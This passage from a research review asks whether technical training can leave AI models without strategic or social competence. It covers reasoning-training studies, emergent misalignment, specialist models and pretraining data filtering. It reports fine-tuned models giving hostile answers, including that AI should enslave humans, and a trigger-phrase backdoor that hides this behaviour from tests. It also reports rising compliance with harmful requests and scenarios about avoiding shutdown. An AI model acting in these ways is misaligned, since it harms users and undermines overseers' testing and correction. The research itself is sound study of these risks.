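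Dividing by the mathematics gain distorts the index in another way. The version trained on short solutions lost less than the version trained on long reasoning, but its index is worse (−250 against −41) because it learned less mathematics. On the other reasoning tasks, the paper reports an index of 80 for reinforcement learning and 69 for long-reasoning fine-tuning, but recalculating from the scores in the same table gives 84 and 86. The plain average is still higher for reinforcement learning, at 51.0 against 45.3.

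Some of the lowest scores cannot be measures of knowledge. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% means that the scoring software rarely found a usable answer. The finished Qwen3-14B assistant shows the same problem without any further training. Switching on its long reasoning lowers its HaluEval score from 70.7 to 5.5 and its IFEval score from 90.5 to 42.9. Forgetting cannot explain these drops, because the model's parameters are the same in both modes.

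Scores on ACPBench rose by more than 50 points after every kind of training, including the kind that barely helped with competition mathematics. The base model scored 10.7, which is lower than guessing would normally give on a multiple-choice test, so it was probably failing to answer in the expected form. Much of the apparent gain in planning may come from learning to finish an answer properly.

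On the tests with sensible starting scores, which are the safest to rely on, reinforcement learning raised scores by 43 points on AIME 2024, 6 on MC-TACO and less than 1 on IFEval. If MC-TACO and IFEval are any guide to abilities outside technical work, these results fit the contingent explanation better than the deep one.

### Longer training

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (supervised fine-tuning), Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *Safetywashing*, suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They fine-tuned the same Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, checked solutions from Qwen3-32B. One pass through the data reproduced the earlier pattern, raising the AIME 2024 score from 14.7 to 44.3 and lowering the IFEval score from 64.2 to 54.3.

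The team then trained for eight passes, or 640 steps, and tested the model along the way. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Benchmark | Before | Step 20 | Step 80 | Step 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.8 | 68.2 | 90.6 | 95.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 63.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 54.5 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 68.4 |
| HaluEval | 54.7 | 50.2 | 72.0 | 72.8 |
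| Length of IFEval replies, in tokens | 3,700 | 28,300 | 8,900 | 3,800 |

Every score fell at first and later rose above its starting level. Replies got longer as scores fell and shorter as scores rose. Early in training, the model had learned to write at length but not to reach a conclusion.

For IFEval, Ren and colleagues removed the reasoning before scoring the reply. They also measured a HaluEval score of 76.0 after a single pass, whereas Huan and colleagues had measured 2.3 after similar training of the same model. The two experiments differ in their data and settings, but a gap that large strongly suggests that scoring caused the HaluEval collapse Huan and colleagues measured.

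Repetition mattered more than the number of different problems. With the same 640 training steps, eight passes over 2,500 problems gave a GPQA Diamond score of 59.9, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8. The quality of the solutions also mattered. Training on short human solutions of mixed quality lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 37.5 to 20.4 and the IFEval score to 52.8, even after eight passes.

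Instruction following recovers less reliably than science and code. Of the seven models (four sizes of Qwen3 and three models from other families), only Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-27B finished above their starting score on IFEval. Granite-4.1-8B fell from 55.2 to 42.3, despite large gains in mathematics and code. Longer training therefore may not restore every ability, and nobody has tested whether skill at predicting people recovers more like science or more like instruction following.

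Ren and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same problems. Fine-tuning did better on all five tests of mathematics, code, science and knowledge, with mixed results elsewhere. But the better of the two reinforcement-learning runs scored only 19.7 on AIME 2024, compared with 55.7 in the 2025 experiment from the same starting model. That weak result is a good reason to accept their caveat that the comparison doesn't establish a general advantage for fine-tuning.

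### The source and amount of training data

Reinforcement learning differs from ordinary fine-tuning in its data as well as its method, because the model usually learns from several of its own answers to each problem. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference in data explains the gap between the two methods. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and evaluated it on 12 tests of science, planning, language and other subjects. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these tests from 33.8 to 43.8.

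They then fine-tuned the starting model on one correct solution per problem. Solutions written by the reinforcement-learning model gave better results outside mathematics than solutions from the stronger Qwen3-14B, and a mixture with 70% from the reinforcement-learning model did better still. Neither source matched reinforcement learning at this scale.

To match the amount of data used in reinforcement learning, which had eight attempts per problem, the team next built a fine-tuning set of about 138,000 attempts, including some 98,000 with wrong final answers. Outside mathematics, fine-tuning on this set did about as well as reinforcement learning. A version with 90% of its attempts from the reinforcement-learning model and 10% from Qwen3-14B did better. On a second starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture and reinforcement learning effectively tied, with scores of 42.6 and 42.5.

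This is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't have to damage other abilities. It is weaker evidence that developers can skip reinforcement learning, because most of the data in the best mixture came from a model that had already been trained with it.

The size of the general improvement is also doubtful. Eight of the ten points that reinforcement learning gained came from three tests on which the starting model had done very badly. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, the score rose from 9.2 to 45.7. Ren and colleagues measured the same starting model at 34.8 on a sample of MMLU-Pro questions, so 9.2 was evidently far below its actual ability. Fine-tuning on solutions from Qwen3-14B lowered the score to 1.1, far below what guessing would achieve. Much of the dispute over which method generalises may therefore be about which one trains a base model to give answers that the scoring software can read.

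In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained each of two Qwen models with fine-tuning and, separately, with reinforcement learning, using identical data. They compared the results using a sparse crosscoder, which describes the internal activity of several models with one common set of features. Most features were present both before and after training. Fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training.

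To find features that might explain transfer, the team chose questions that the starting model got wrong and the model trained with reinforcement learning got right. They kept the features that were more active in the trained model on every task. Switching these features off made the trained model worse at other tasks, and strengthening them in the starting model made it better. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't settle what the features do. The starting model may have been able to answer some of the chosen questions in a different format, in which case the features could partly control how a model states its answer.

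### When training displaces a useful method

Reinforcement learning can also lower a model's scores outside mathematics. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one model's scores rose while the other's fell. Fine-tuning on solutions from a Qwen model lowered Gemma's scores on every test outside mathematics but raised Qwen's on some tests of knowledge and planning.

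The team explains this by separating the choice of a method from its execution. They had a language model sort 16 answers to each of 240 questions by method. After reinforcement learning, Qwen used an average of 2.66 methods per question, down from 3.24. About 13% of its answers used a method that was absent from the 16 earlier answers to the same question.

In their mathematical model, training changes the probability of choosing method z on a new question x′ as follows:

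p_after(z | x′) ∝ p_before(z | x′) × Π_i [p_after(z | x_i) / p_before(z | x_i)]^c_i

Here x_i is a training problem, and c_i measures how much the model's representation of the new question overlaps with its representation of that problem. A method that training made more likely on similar problems also becomes more likely on the new question.

Suppose a model predicts a colleague's reaction by adding up costs and benefits 30% of the time and by considering what the colleague knows 70% of the time. Training on one mathematics problem raises the calculating method's probability on that problem from 50% to 90% and lowers the other's from 50% to 10%, multiplying them by 1.8 and 0.2. If the overlap is 1, the weights for predicting the colleague's reaction become 0.54 and 0.14, so the model calculates 79% of the time. With an overlap of 0.5 the figure is 56%, and with no overlap it stays at 30%.

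Forgetting occurs when none of the methods that training favours most work on the new question. In the theory, reinforcement learning strengthens every method that solves the training problems, while fine-tuning strengthens only those the teacher demonstrated. Fine-tuning is therefore more likely to remove a useful method, especially if the teacher is very different from the student.

The theory assumes a much simpler model than a real one, with training problems that don't overlap, and it can't be used to determine in advance how much algebra and office politics overlap. But it does show how a model could keep a social skill and stop using it. In a related case from the experiments, mathematics training made Gemma less likely to solve a puzzle called BoxNet on the first attempt but more likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts.

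### What is agreed and what is disputed

It is now fairly clear that training on mathematics alone can raise scores in science and code. However, brief fine-tuning on another model's long solutions can make a model worse at ordinary requests. Researchers disagree about why reinforcement learning usually does less harm. Huan et al. and Shi et al. point to the method itself, while Hou et al. point to the data. Ren et al. point to the length of training, the quality of the solutions and the ability of the starting model.

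These explanations overlap, because reinforcement learning automatically supplies many answers in the model's own style, the kind of data Hou and colleagues found most useful. The findings of Cheng and colleagues count against the idea that any one method is always safe. It is also unclear how much of the measured loss is real forgetting, since several of the largest changes involve scores below chance.

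The dispute matters less than it seems for a developer who hopes technical training will leave a model ignorant of people. Every proposed improvement in training reduces the damage to other abilities, and developers have the same commercial reason to adopt these improvements as the makers of specialized medical models.

### Technical data that changes social behaviour

Technical training can change how a model treats people even when the data contain nothing about people. Ren and colleagues gave their models 300 harmful requests before and after the mathematics training. The share that Qwen3-14B-Base fully carried out rose from 20.0% to 53.7%. When they trained it on the same problems and final solutions without the long reasoning, the share rose only to 23.3%. After the long-reasoning training, the model often raised objections and then dismissed them, for example by deciding that an answer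 would serve educational purposes.

A more surprising case is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the reply didn't mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what it suggested for someone who was bored. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

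In a control experiment, the team used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a security class, and the effect almost disappeared. The apparent purpose of the answer therefore mattered, not only the flaws in the code, and a model could respond to that difference only if it already had some grasp of what it means to deceive a user. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular phrase. It then gave hostile answers only to prompts with that phrase, so a test without it would have missed the problem.

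Later work found the effect in many other settings. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models, some as small as half a billion parameters, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers also produced it with reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers. They traced it partly to internal features associated with villainous characters in the pretraining text, and largely reversed it by training on a few hundred good examples.

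These experiments suggest that developers cannot confine the effects of technical training to technical tasks. Programming examples can also teach a model how to treat the user, and the model may apply that lesson everywhere. Someone who checks only whether the data mention people or politics would not anticipate this.

These results give very little evidence about strategic competence. A model that writes that it would like to rule the world shows a propensity, or at least a habit of speech, but it may be no better at bargaining, predicting a rival or hiding a plan than it was before. The same applies to the increase in harmful answers after mathematics training, because a model may already have been able to do what it previously declined to do. Detecting a change in skill would require running a test such as Slater and colleagues' belief task before and after training.

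### How far to discount tests without social questions

None of the six studies of reasoning training describes a dedicated test of theory of mind, persuasion, bargaining or a model's knowledge of its own situation. A few of their benchmarks include related material. BIG-Bench Hard, which Hou and colleagues used, covers sarcasm and judgements about causes, HeadQA has some psychology questions among its medical ones, and Shi and colleagues used CommonsenseQA. But this material is either a small part of the score or only loosely connected to planning around other people. The emergent misalignment questions are social, but they measure what a model is inclined to say rather than its social ability.

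Stable scores on other tests are weak evidence about an untested skill, as the legal model that Thede and colleagues tested showed. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, its scores on four tests of science and medicine fell by 2 to 8 points, but its score on CommonsenseQA fell much further, from 77.6 to 30.1. Part of that drop may again be a problem with the form of the answers.

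Evaluators should also check a fall in general scores before treating it as a loss of strategic knowledge. They should count scores below chance as missing data. If a model does badly only when it reasons at length, they should allow it enough output length to reach a final answer and score only that answer.

Given these limitations, the studies suggest only that careful technical training usually preserves most of a model's general ability and sometimes improves it. The evidence on strategic competence is only indirect. For example, Claude scores higher on altered belief stories when it reasons before answering. But that comparison switches reasoning on and off in one finished model trained on far more than mathematics, so it cannot show what technical training contributed.

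## Looking for systems that have one competence without the other

Every model in the studies of specialists and reasoning training was trained on a broad sample of human writing before its technical training began. Systems that had no opportunity to learn one kind of competence are a cleaner test of whether the two can be separated. Some of these systems are trained only on technical data, such as DNA sequences or weather records. Others are general language models whose developers kept a subject out of the training text.

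### Models of genomes, proteins and weather

Evo 2, a model of DNA from the Arc Institute and its partners, learns in much the same way as a language model, but it continues stretches of DNA instead of text (Stanford University, 2025). In *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi and colleagues (2026) describe training it on 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA, from organisms of every major kind. Without further training, it predicts the effects of mutations, including variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. It can also generate new sequences on the scale of a whole genome. Some of its internal features correspond to biological structures, such as the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out.

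Evo 2 cannot represent a person's beliefs or its own situation. Its inputs and outputs are strings of DNA letters, so nobody can describe a negotiation to it or ask it what a rival wants. It was trained only to predict the next letter. Predicting a genome doesn't require knowing what any farmer had in mind, even when the genome carries traces of human activity, such as the effects of breeding on wheat. The sequences also contain no facts about how developers build and test models, which a system would need for situational awareness as Berglund and colleagues define it.

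Protein models show that this kind of technical skill improves with scale. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained new versions of Meta's ESM-2 design, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. They then compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. For non-viral proteins, the average rank correlation was 0.23 higher for the largest model than for the smallest, although none of the training data was about people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape, also learned from protein sequences, along with shapes that laboratories had determined.

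Weather models are a third case. Google DeepMind's first public cyclone model, from 2025, learned from a reconstruction of past global weather and from records of nearly 5,000 storms. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the current model can give an extra day of warning. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, in the 2026 season up to early September, the model predicted storm tracks better than any other publicly available model in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. It also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October, conventional models first put Hurricane Isaias's landfall near south-eastern Louisiana, while the DeepMind model correctly indicated the western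 Florida Panhandle.

These models show that the two competences can be separated, because each has excellent technical ability and no strategic knowledge. But their ability is very narrow. A scientist also chooses a question, reads earlier work, writes software and notices that a sample is contaminated, and none of these models does any of that. This also makes them hard to compare fairly with general-purpose models. For example, a chatbot asked for a storm's track would normally look up a weather model's forecast rather than calculate its own.

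Such a system can still be dangerous as a tool. Maiwald and colleagues warn that specialised biological models could help someone design a hazardous pathogen, and a general-purpose agent could use such a model as a tool.

### Opponents in games and proofs in geometry

Game-playing systems plan around an opponent, but their competence is technical in the same sense as proving that an auction has an equilibrium. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and beat the strongest programs of its time. It looks for moves that hold up against the best replies it can find, so knowing that a particular opponent is tired or overconfident would not change its play. Pluribus, a poker program from 2019, learned to bluff without studying any human games, because bluffing at the right frequency is part of playing the game well.

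In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate alliances in private and are free to break them, so the game requires knowledge of people. Meta's Cicero, from 2022, combined a planning program with a dialogue model, and over 40 online games it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once. It comes fairly close to being a counterexample in the other direction, because it could negotiate with people without any particular skill in science. However, Meta built the dialogue model from a language model that had already learned from internet text, and then trained it on tens of thousands of human games. Cicero needed this human data because it had to talk to people in a way they would accept, whereas self-play was enough for poker.

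Geometry allows a rough comparison between a purely technical system and general-purpose models. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, pairs a program that derives geometric facts with a small language model that suggests extra points and lines to draw. The language model learned from about 100 million synthetic examples and no human text. The system solved 25 of 30 problems from past mathematical olympiads, while GPT-4 solved none.

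That lead lasted at most a year and a half. In July 2025, experimental general-purpose reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including the geometry problem, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. This shows that a technical system's advantage over general models can disappear quickly in a field that people normally write about in words. It doesn't show which approach is more efficient, because the problem sets differed and the general models probably used far more computing power.

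### Which specialists start from a general model

A system can look purely technical and still have started as a general language model. The table gives the starting points of ten well-known systems. Three of them write formal proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

| System | Task | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | Genomes | New model, trained on DNA |
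| ESM-2 | Proteins | New model, trained on protein sequences |
| Google DeepMind's cyclone model | Hurricane forecasts | New model, trained on weather records |
| AlphaZero | Board games | New model, trained by self-play |
| AlphaGeometry | Geometry proofs | New model, trained on synthetic examples |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, largest version | Formal proofs | DeepSeek-V3, a general model |
| Kimina-Prover | Formal proofs | Qwen2.5, a general model |
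| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Formal proofs | Qwen3, a general model |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Mathematics | Qwen2.5, a general model |
| MedGemma | Medicine | Gemma 3, a general model |

The ten systems in the table are familiar names, not a random sample, so the even split doesn't indicate how common each starting point is. In the table, developers train a new model when the data are not text, and mostly start from a general one when the system has to read or write something close to text. AlphaGeometry is the exception, probably because geometry can be written in a compact notation and a program can generate as many examples as the developers want.

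The three provers matter most for the question of whether the two competences can be separated. Each prover started with whatever its general model had learned about institutions, persuasion and language models. A user who saw only its output might mistake it for a narrow system like Evo 2, because Lean proofs contain no information about people. Its developers may not have tested whether the general model's knowledge survived, but the coding and mathematics specialists that Harmon and colleagues tested kept most of theirs or lost only part of it.

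The clearest reason to start from a general model is that it saves compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used about 15,600 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to train a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that training it further on 305 million tokens of specialist biology took only about 10 GPU-hours. A strong specialist model such as Qwen2.5-Math needs far more additional training than that, but its developers still start with a model that can already understand language and follow instructions.

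The evidence is more mixed on whether broad training makes a model better at the speciality itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) concludes that learning code helps a model learn mathematics. In one experiment, a model with 1.3 billion parameters was trained on 400 billion tokens of code and then on 150 billion tokens of mathematics. It scored 15.3% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 12.1% when the same data was mixed.

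*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) found the opposite when the total amount of training text was fixed. A model trained on the full collection scored 14.38% lower on average across mathematics benchmarks than a model trained without the code. Both results can be true because code can be useful preparation for mathematics and still displace mathematical text. They suggest that a developer with enough technical text and money might lose little by training a narrow model from scratch, so developers probably make the usual choice more for cost and convenience than out of technical necessity.

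### Leaving hazardous biology out of pretraining

A language model that lacks knowledge of one subject is a more demanding test than a protein model, because it can still read, write and reason about everything else. O'Brien and colleagues tried to produce such a model by removing text related to biological weapons from its training data. They worked with proxy knowledge, meaning facts related to these weapons but fairly harmless in themselves.

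The team had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on the subject, and treated any document with two or more of these terms as suspect. The strong filter removed every suspect document, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in the final training stage. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in the final stage a second program checked the suspect documents and kept those it classified as harmless. The team replaced what it had removed, so all the models trained on 550 billion tokens.

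The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. On the first three tests, guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazard-related biology, options not shown | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (broad academic knowledge) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
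| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

The contrast is clearer after applying the same correction for guessing that Harmon and colleagues used. With the weak filter, the estimated share of hazard-related multiple-choice questions that the model could answer fell from 24% to 12%, while the share for MMLU fell only from 26.6% to 26.4%.

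Differences of a few points between single training runs can be accidental. Removing biology is unlikely to explain the seven-point gain on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a story. The loss of biology knowledge is more convincing because it appeared in all four filtered models that the team trained. They scored between 34.0% and 36.8% on the multiple-choice version and between 24.4% and 26.8% with the options hidden.

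O'Brien and colleagues also tried to rule out hidden knowledge and lucky guesses. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the original questions, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. They then gave the filtered and unfiltered models extra practice with multiple-choice questions on other subjects. Both gained about two points, so the filtered model's low score did not come from unfamiliarity with the format.

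Retraining gave further evidence that the knowledge was missing. A specialist model whose knowledge is only hidden may recover it after 50 to 100 examples, but the filtered models resisted relearning the removed subject through up to 10,000 steps of training on it. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore any of their biology knowledge, while the same training quickly undid a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model.

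The filtered models could still use hazardous facts when these were supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to reason with them. Similarly, a model whose knowledge of institutions had been filtered out could read about a ministry on the web and then plan around it, if its general understanding of people was intact.

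The models are also weak by current standards. They have 6.9 billion parameters, were not trained to follow instructions and cannot work as agents. The tests measure recall rather than practical skill. The experiment separates one part of technical knowledge from the rest, which is a smaller step than separating technical from strategic competence.

### Later filtering experiments and the effect of scale

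Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic obtained a weaker version of the same result at about the same time. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), they removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly, and the mathematics results were noisy. When a much stronger model also checked the documents, filtering slightly raised accuracy on the weapons questions, even though that model had been the best at recognising harmful documents in a trial on synthetic examples. Deciding which text belongs to a subject is therefore hard even when the subject is a fairly distinct part of science.

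Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to train models that knew biology but not medicine, a closely related subject. The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the researchers filtered either whole documents or only the medical words and phrases within them. When they filtered only words and phrases, the largest model scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on biology or other subjects. A model trained on unfiltered text could predict medical writing equally well with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, the figure was about 1/30.

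Rathi and Radford found that filtering training data became more effective as models got larger. If a single reasoning ability served every subject, filtering should work less well as models improve. Maiwald and colleagues also found that filtering became more effective with size when they removed viruses from the training data of protein models. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models on viral mutations, but 99% as much on other mutations.

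So far, larger models have not filled the gap by themselves, which favours the view that knowledge of a subject comes mainly from text (or sequences) about that subject. But the range of sizes is small, and even the largest of these models is tiny compared with a leading commercial system. A model that can do original research might reconstruct facts that a model with 1.8 billion parameters cannot. Missing facts about viruses may also be harder to reconstruct than missing facts about people, because other text gives many clues to how people behave.

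Someone with the right data can undo filtering cheaply. Maiwald and colleagues restored the largest protein model's performance on viruses with further training that would cost $47 to $79. They estimate that the longest retraining run in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the data are the expensive part, since the collection of questions and papers they used cost its makers more than $200,000. That defence would be much weaker for strategic knowledge, because anyone can download novels, court records and books on negotiation, while specialist papers on dangerous viruses are scarce.

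Another method leaves the training text intact. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to concentrate a model's knowledge of biology in chosen parameters while it learns from Wikipedia, so that developers can delete those parameters afterwards. Maiwald and colleagues point out that such methods can produce two models from one training run, one with the dangerous knowledge for trusted users and one without it. This would make separation less expensive for a developer who wants to sell both.

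Some developers already filter training data for safety. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms. *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, an Arc Institute announcement, adds that they made sure the model would not give productive answers about such pathogens. OpenAI said it had filtered harmful content, especially on biosecurity, from the pretraining data of its 2025 open-weight model (Fortune, 2025). Both developers removed some dangerous technical knowledge, but they have much less reason to remove strategic knowledge because it is useful to almost every customer.

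### Withholding writing about AI

One experiment did remove text relevant to strategic knowledge, particularly a model's knowledge of its own situation. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, filtered out documents about AI in general and about hostile machines, such as the computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The team again used models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens of text, and then trained them as assistants.

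The filtered model kept its technical ability. The filtered and unfiltered assistants both scored 35% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 53% on MMLU. Across seven benchmarks, the filtered model averaged 48% and the unfiltered one 49%. The largest difference was five points, on a test about the letters within words, which has no obvious connection with AI. Each version was trained only once, so that difference may be due to chance.

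The filter also changed how the models described an AI's behaviour. Before the assistant training, Tice and colleagues gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. On the main set of questions, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. This result concerns propensity, since both models could read the scenarios and pick either option.

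It is less clear how much the filtered model learned about itself. The filter deliberately kept basic facts about AI, and the later training on 2.15 million conversations could have taught the model a lot about being an assistant. None of the seven benchmarks tests whether a model can recognise an evaluation or predict how its answers will affect its own future. The experiment therefore shows that a model doesn't need extensive training text about AI to do school mathematics, but it doesn't establish that the filtered model lacked situational awareness.

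Developers may also prefer to add text about AI rather than filter it out. Tice and colleagues trained another model on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well, and it chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time. A company that wants good behaviour would have reason to add such documents, which give the model more material about its own situation. The team still sees a use for filtering out some text, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest removing research papers that describe strategies for deception and sabotage by AI systems.

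### Withholding technical text and social text

As expected, models trained without code in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* were much worse at programming but slightly better at everyday common sense. Compared with them, the model trained on the full data scored 2.39% lower on HellaSwag and 2.11% lower on PIQA. Models trained without mathematical text were much worse at mathematics and also did somewhat better on HellaSwag. The total amount of text was fixed, so these gains probably came from training on more of everything else. HellaSwag covers only the simplest part of strategic knowledge, but a developer could evidently build a model that has everyday common sense and is poor at programming.

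Building a scientific assistant without strategic competence would require removing social text instead. The closest evidence comes from a study that traced the influence of training documents but did not remove any. Matlin and colleagues (2026) estimated how strongly each document in a large sample of pretraining text affected the answers of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They sorted the documents into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, such as forum discussions about health. They compared which groups mattered for four tests: Social IQa, the social science part of MMLU, its science and mathematics part, and a set of school science questions.

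According to the Georgia Tech summary of the work, the groups of training text that supported Social IQa were unlike those that supported any of the other three tests. This suggests that everyday social reasoning has partly separate sources, which helps anyone who wants to filter it out. But even the social science questions relied on different text from Social IQa. Strategic knowledge includes both judging what a person will do next and knowing how institutions work, so filtering out the sources of one could leave much of the other in place.

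An influence estimate also cannot predict what a model would learn from the remaining text if the most influential groups were missing. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, learned some basic French from a few phrases inside the English documents it was trained on. Social information is scattered far more widely than French was in those documents. A report on a failed bridge may explain why an engineer kept quiet, and a discussion of a software bug may show one programmer trying to persuade another. Removing such documents entirely would lose a lot of technical text, and removing only the social sentences would require a program that can recognise them reliably.

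O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering removes precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents, such as how a particular virus mutates, but does little against tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without precise knowledge. Strategic competence seems to involve some of each. The tactics that safety researchers use to catch a deceptive model are precise and appear in relatively few documents, so a filter could probably remove them. A model trained on almost any large collection of human writing, however, could learn that a frightened employee may lie to a manager.
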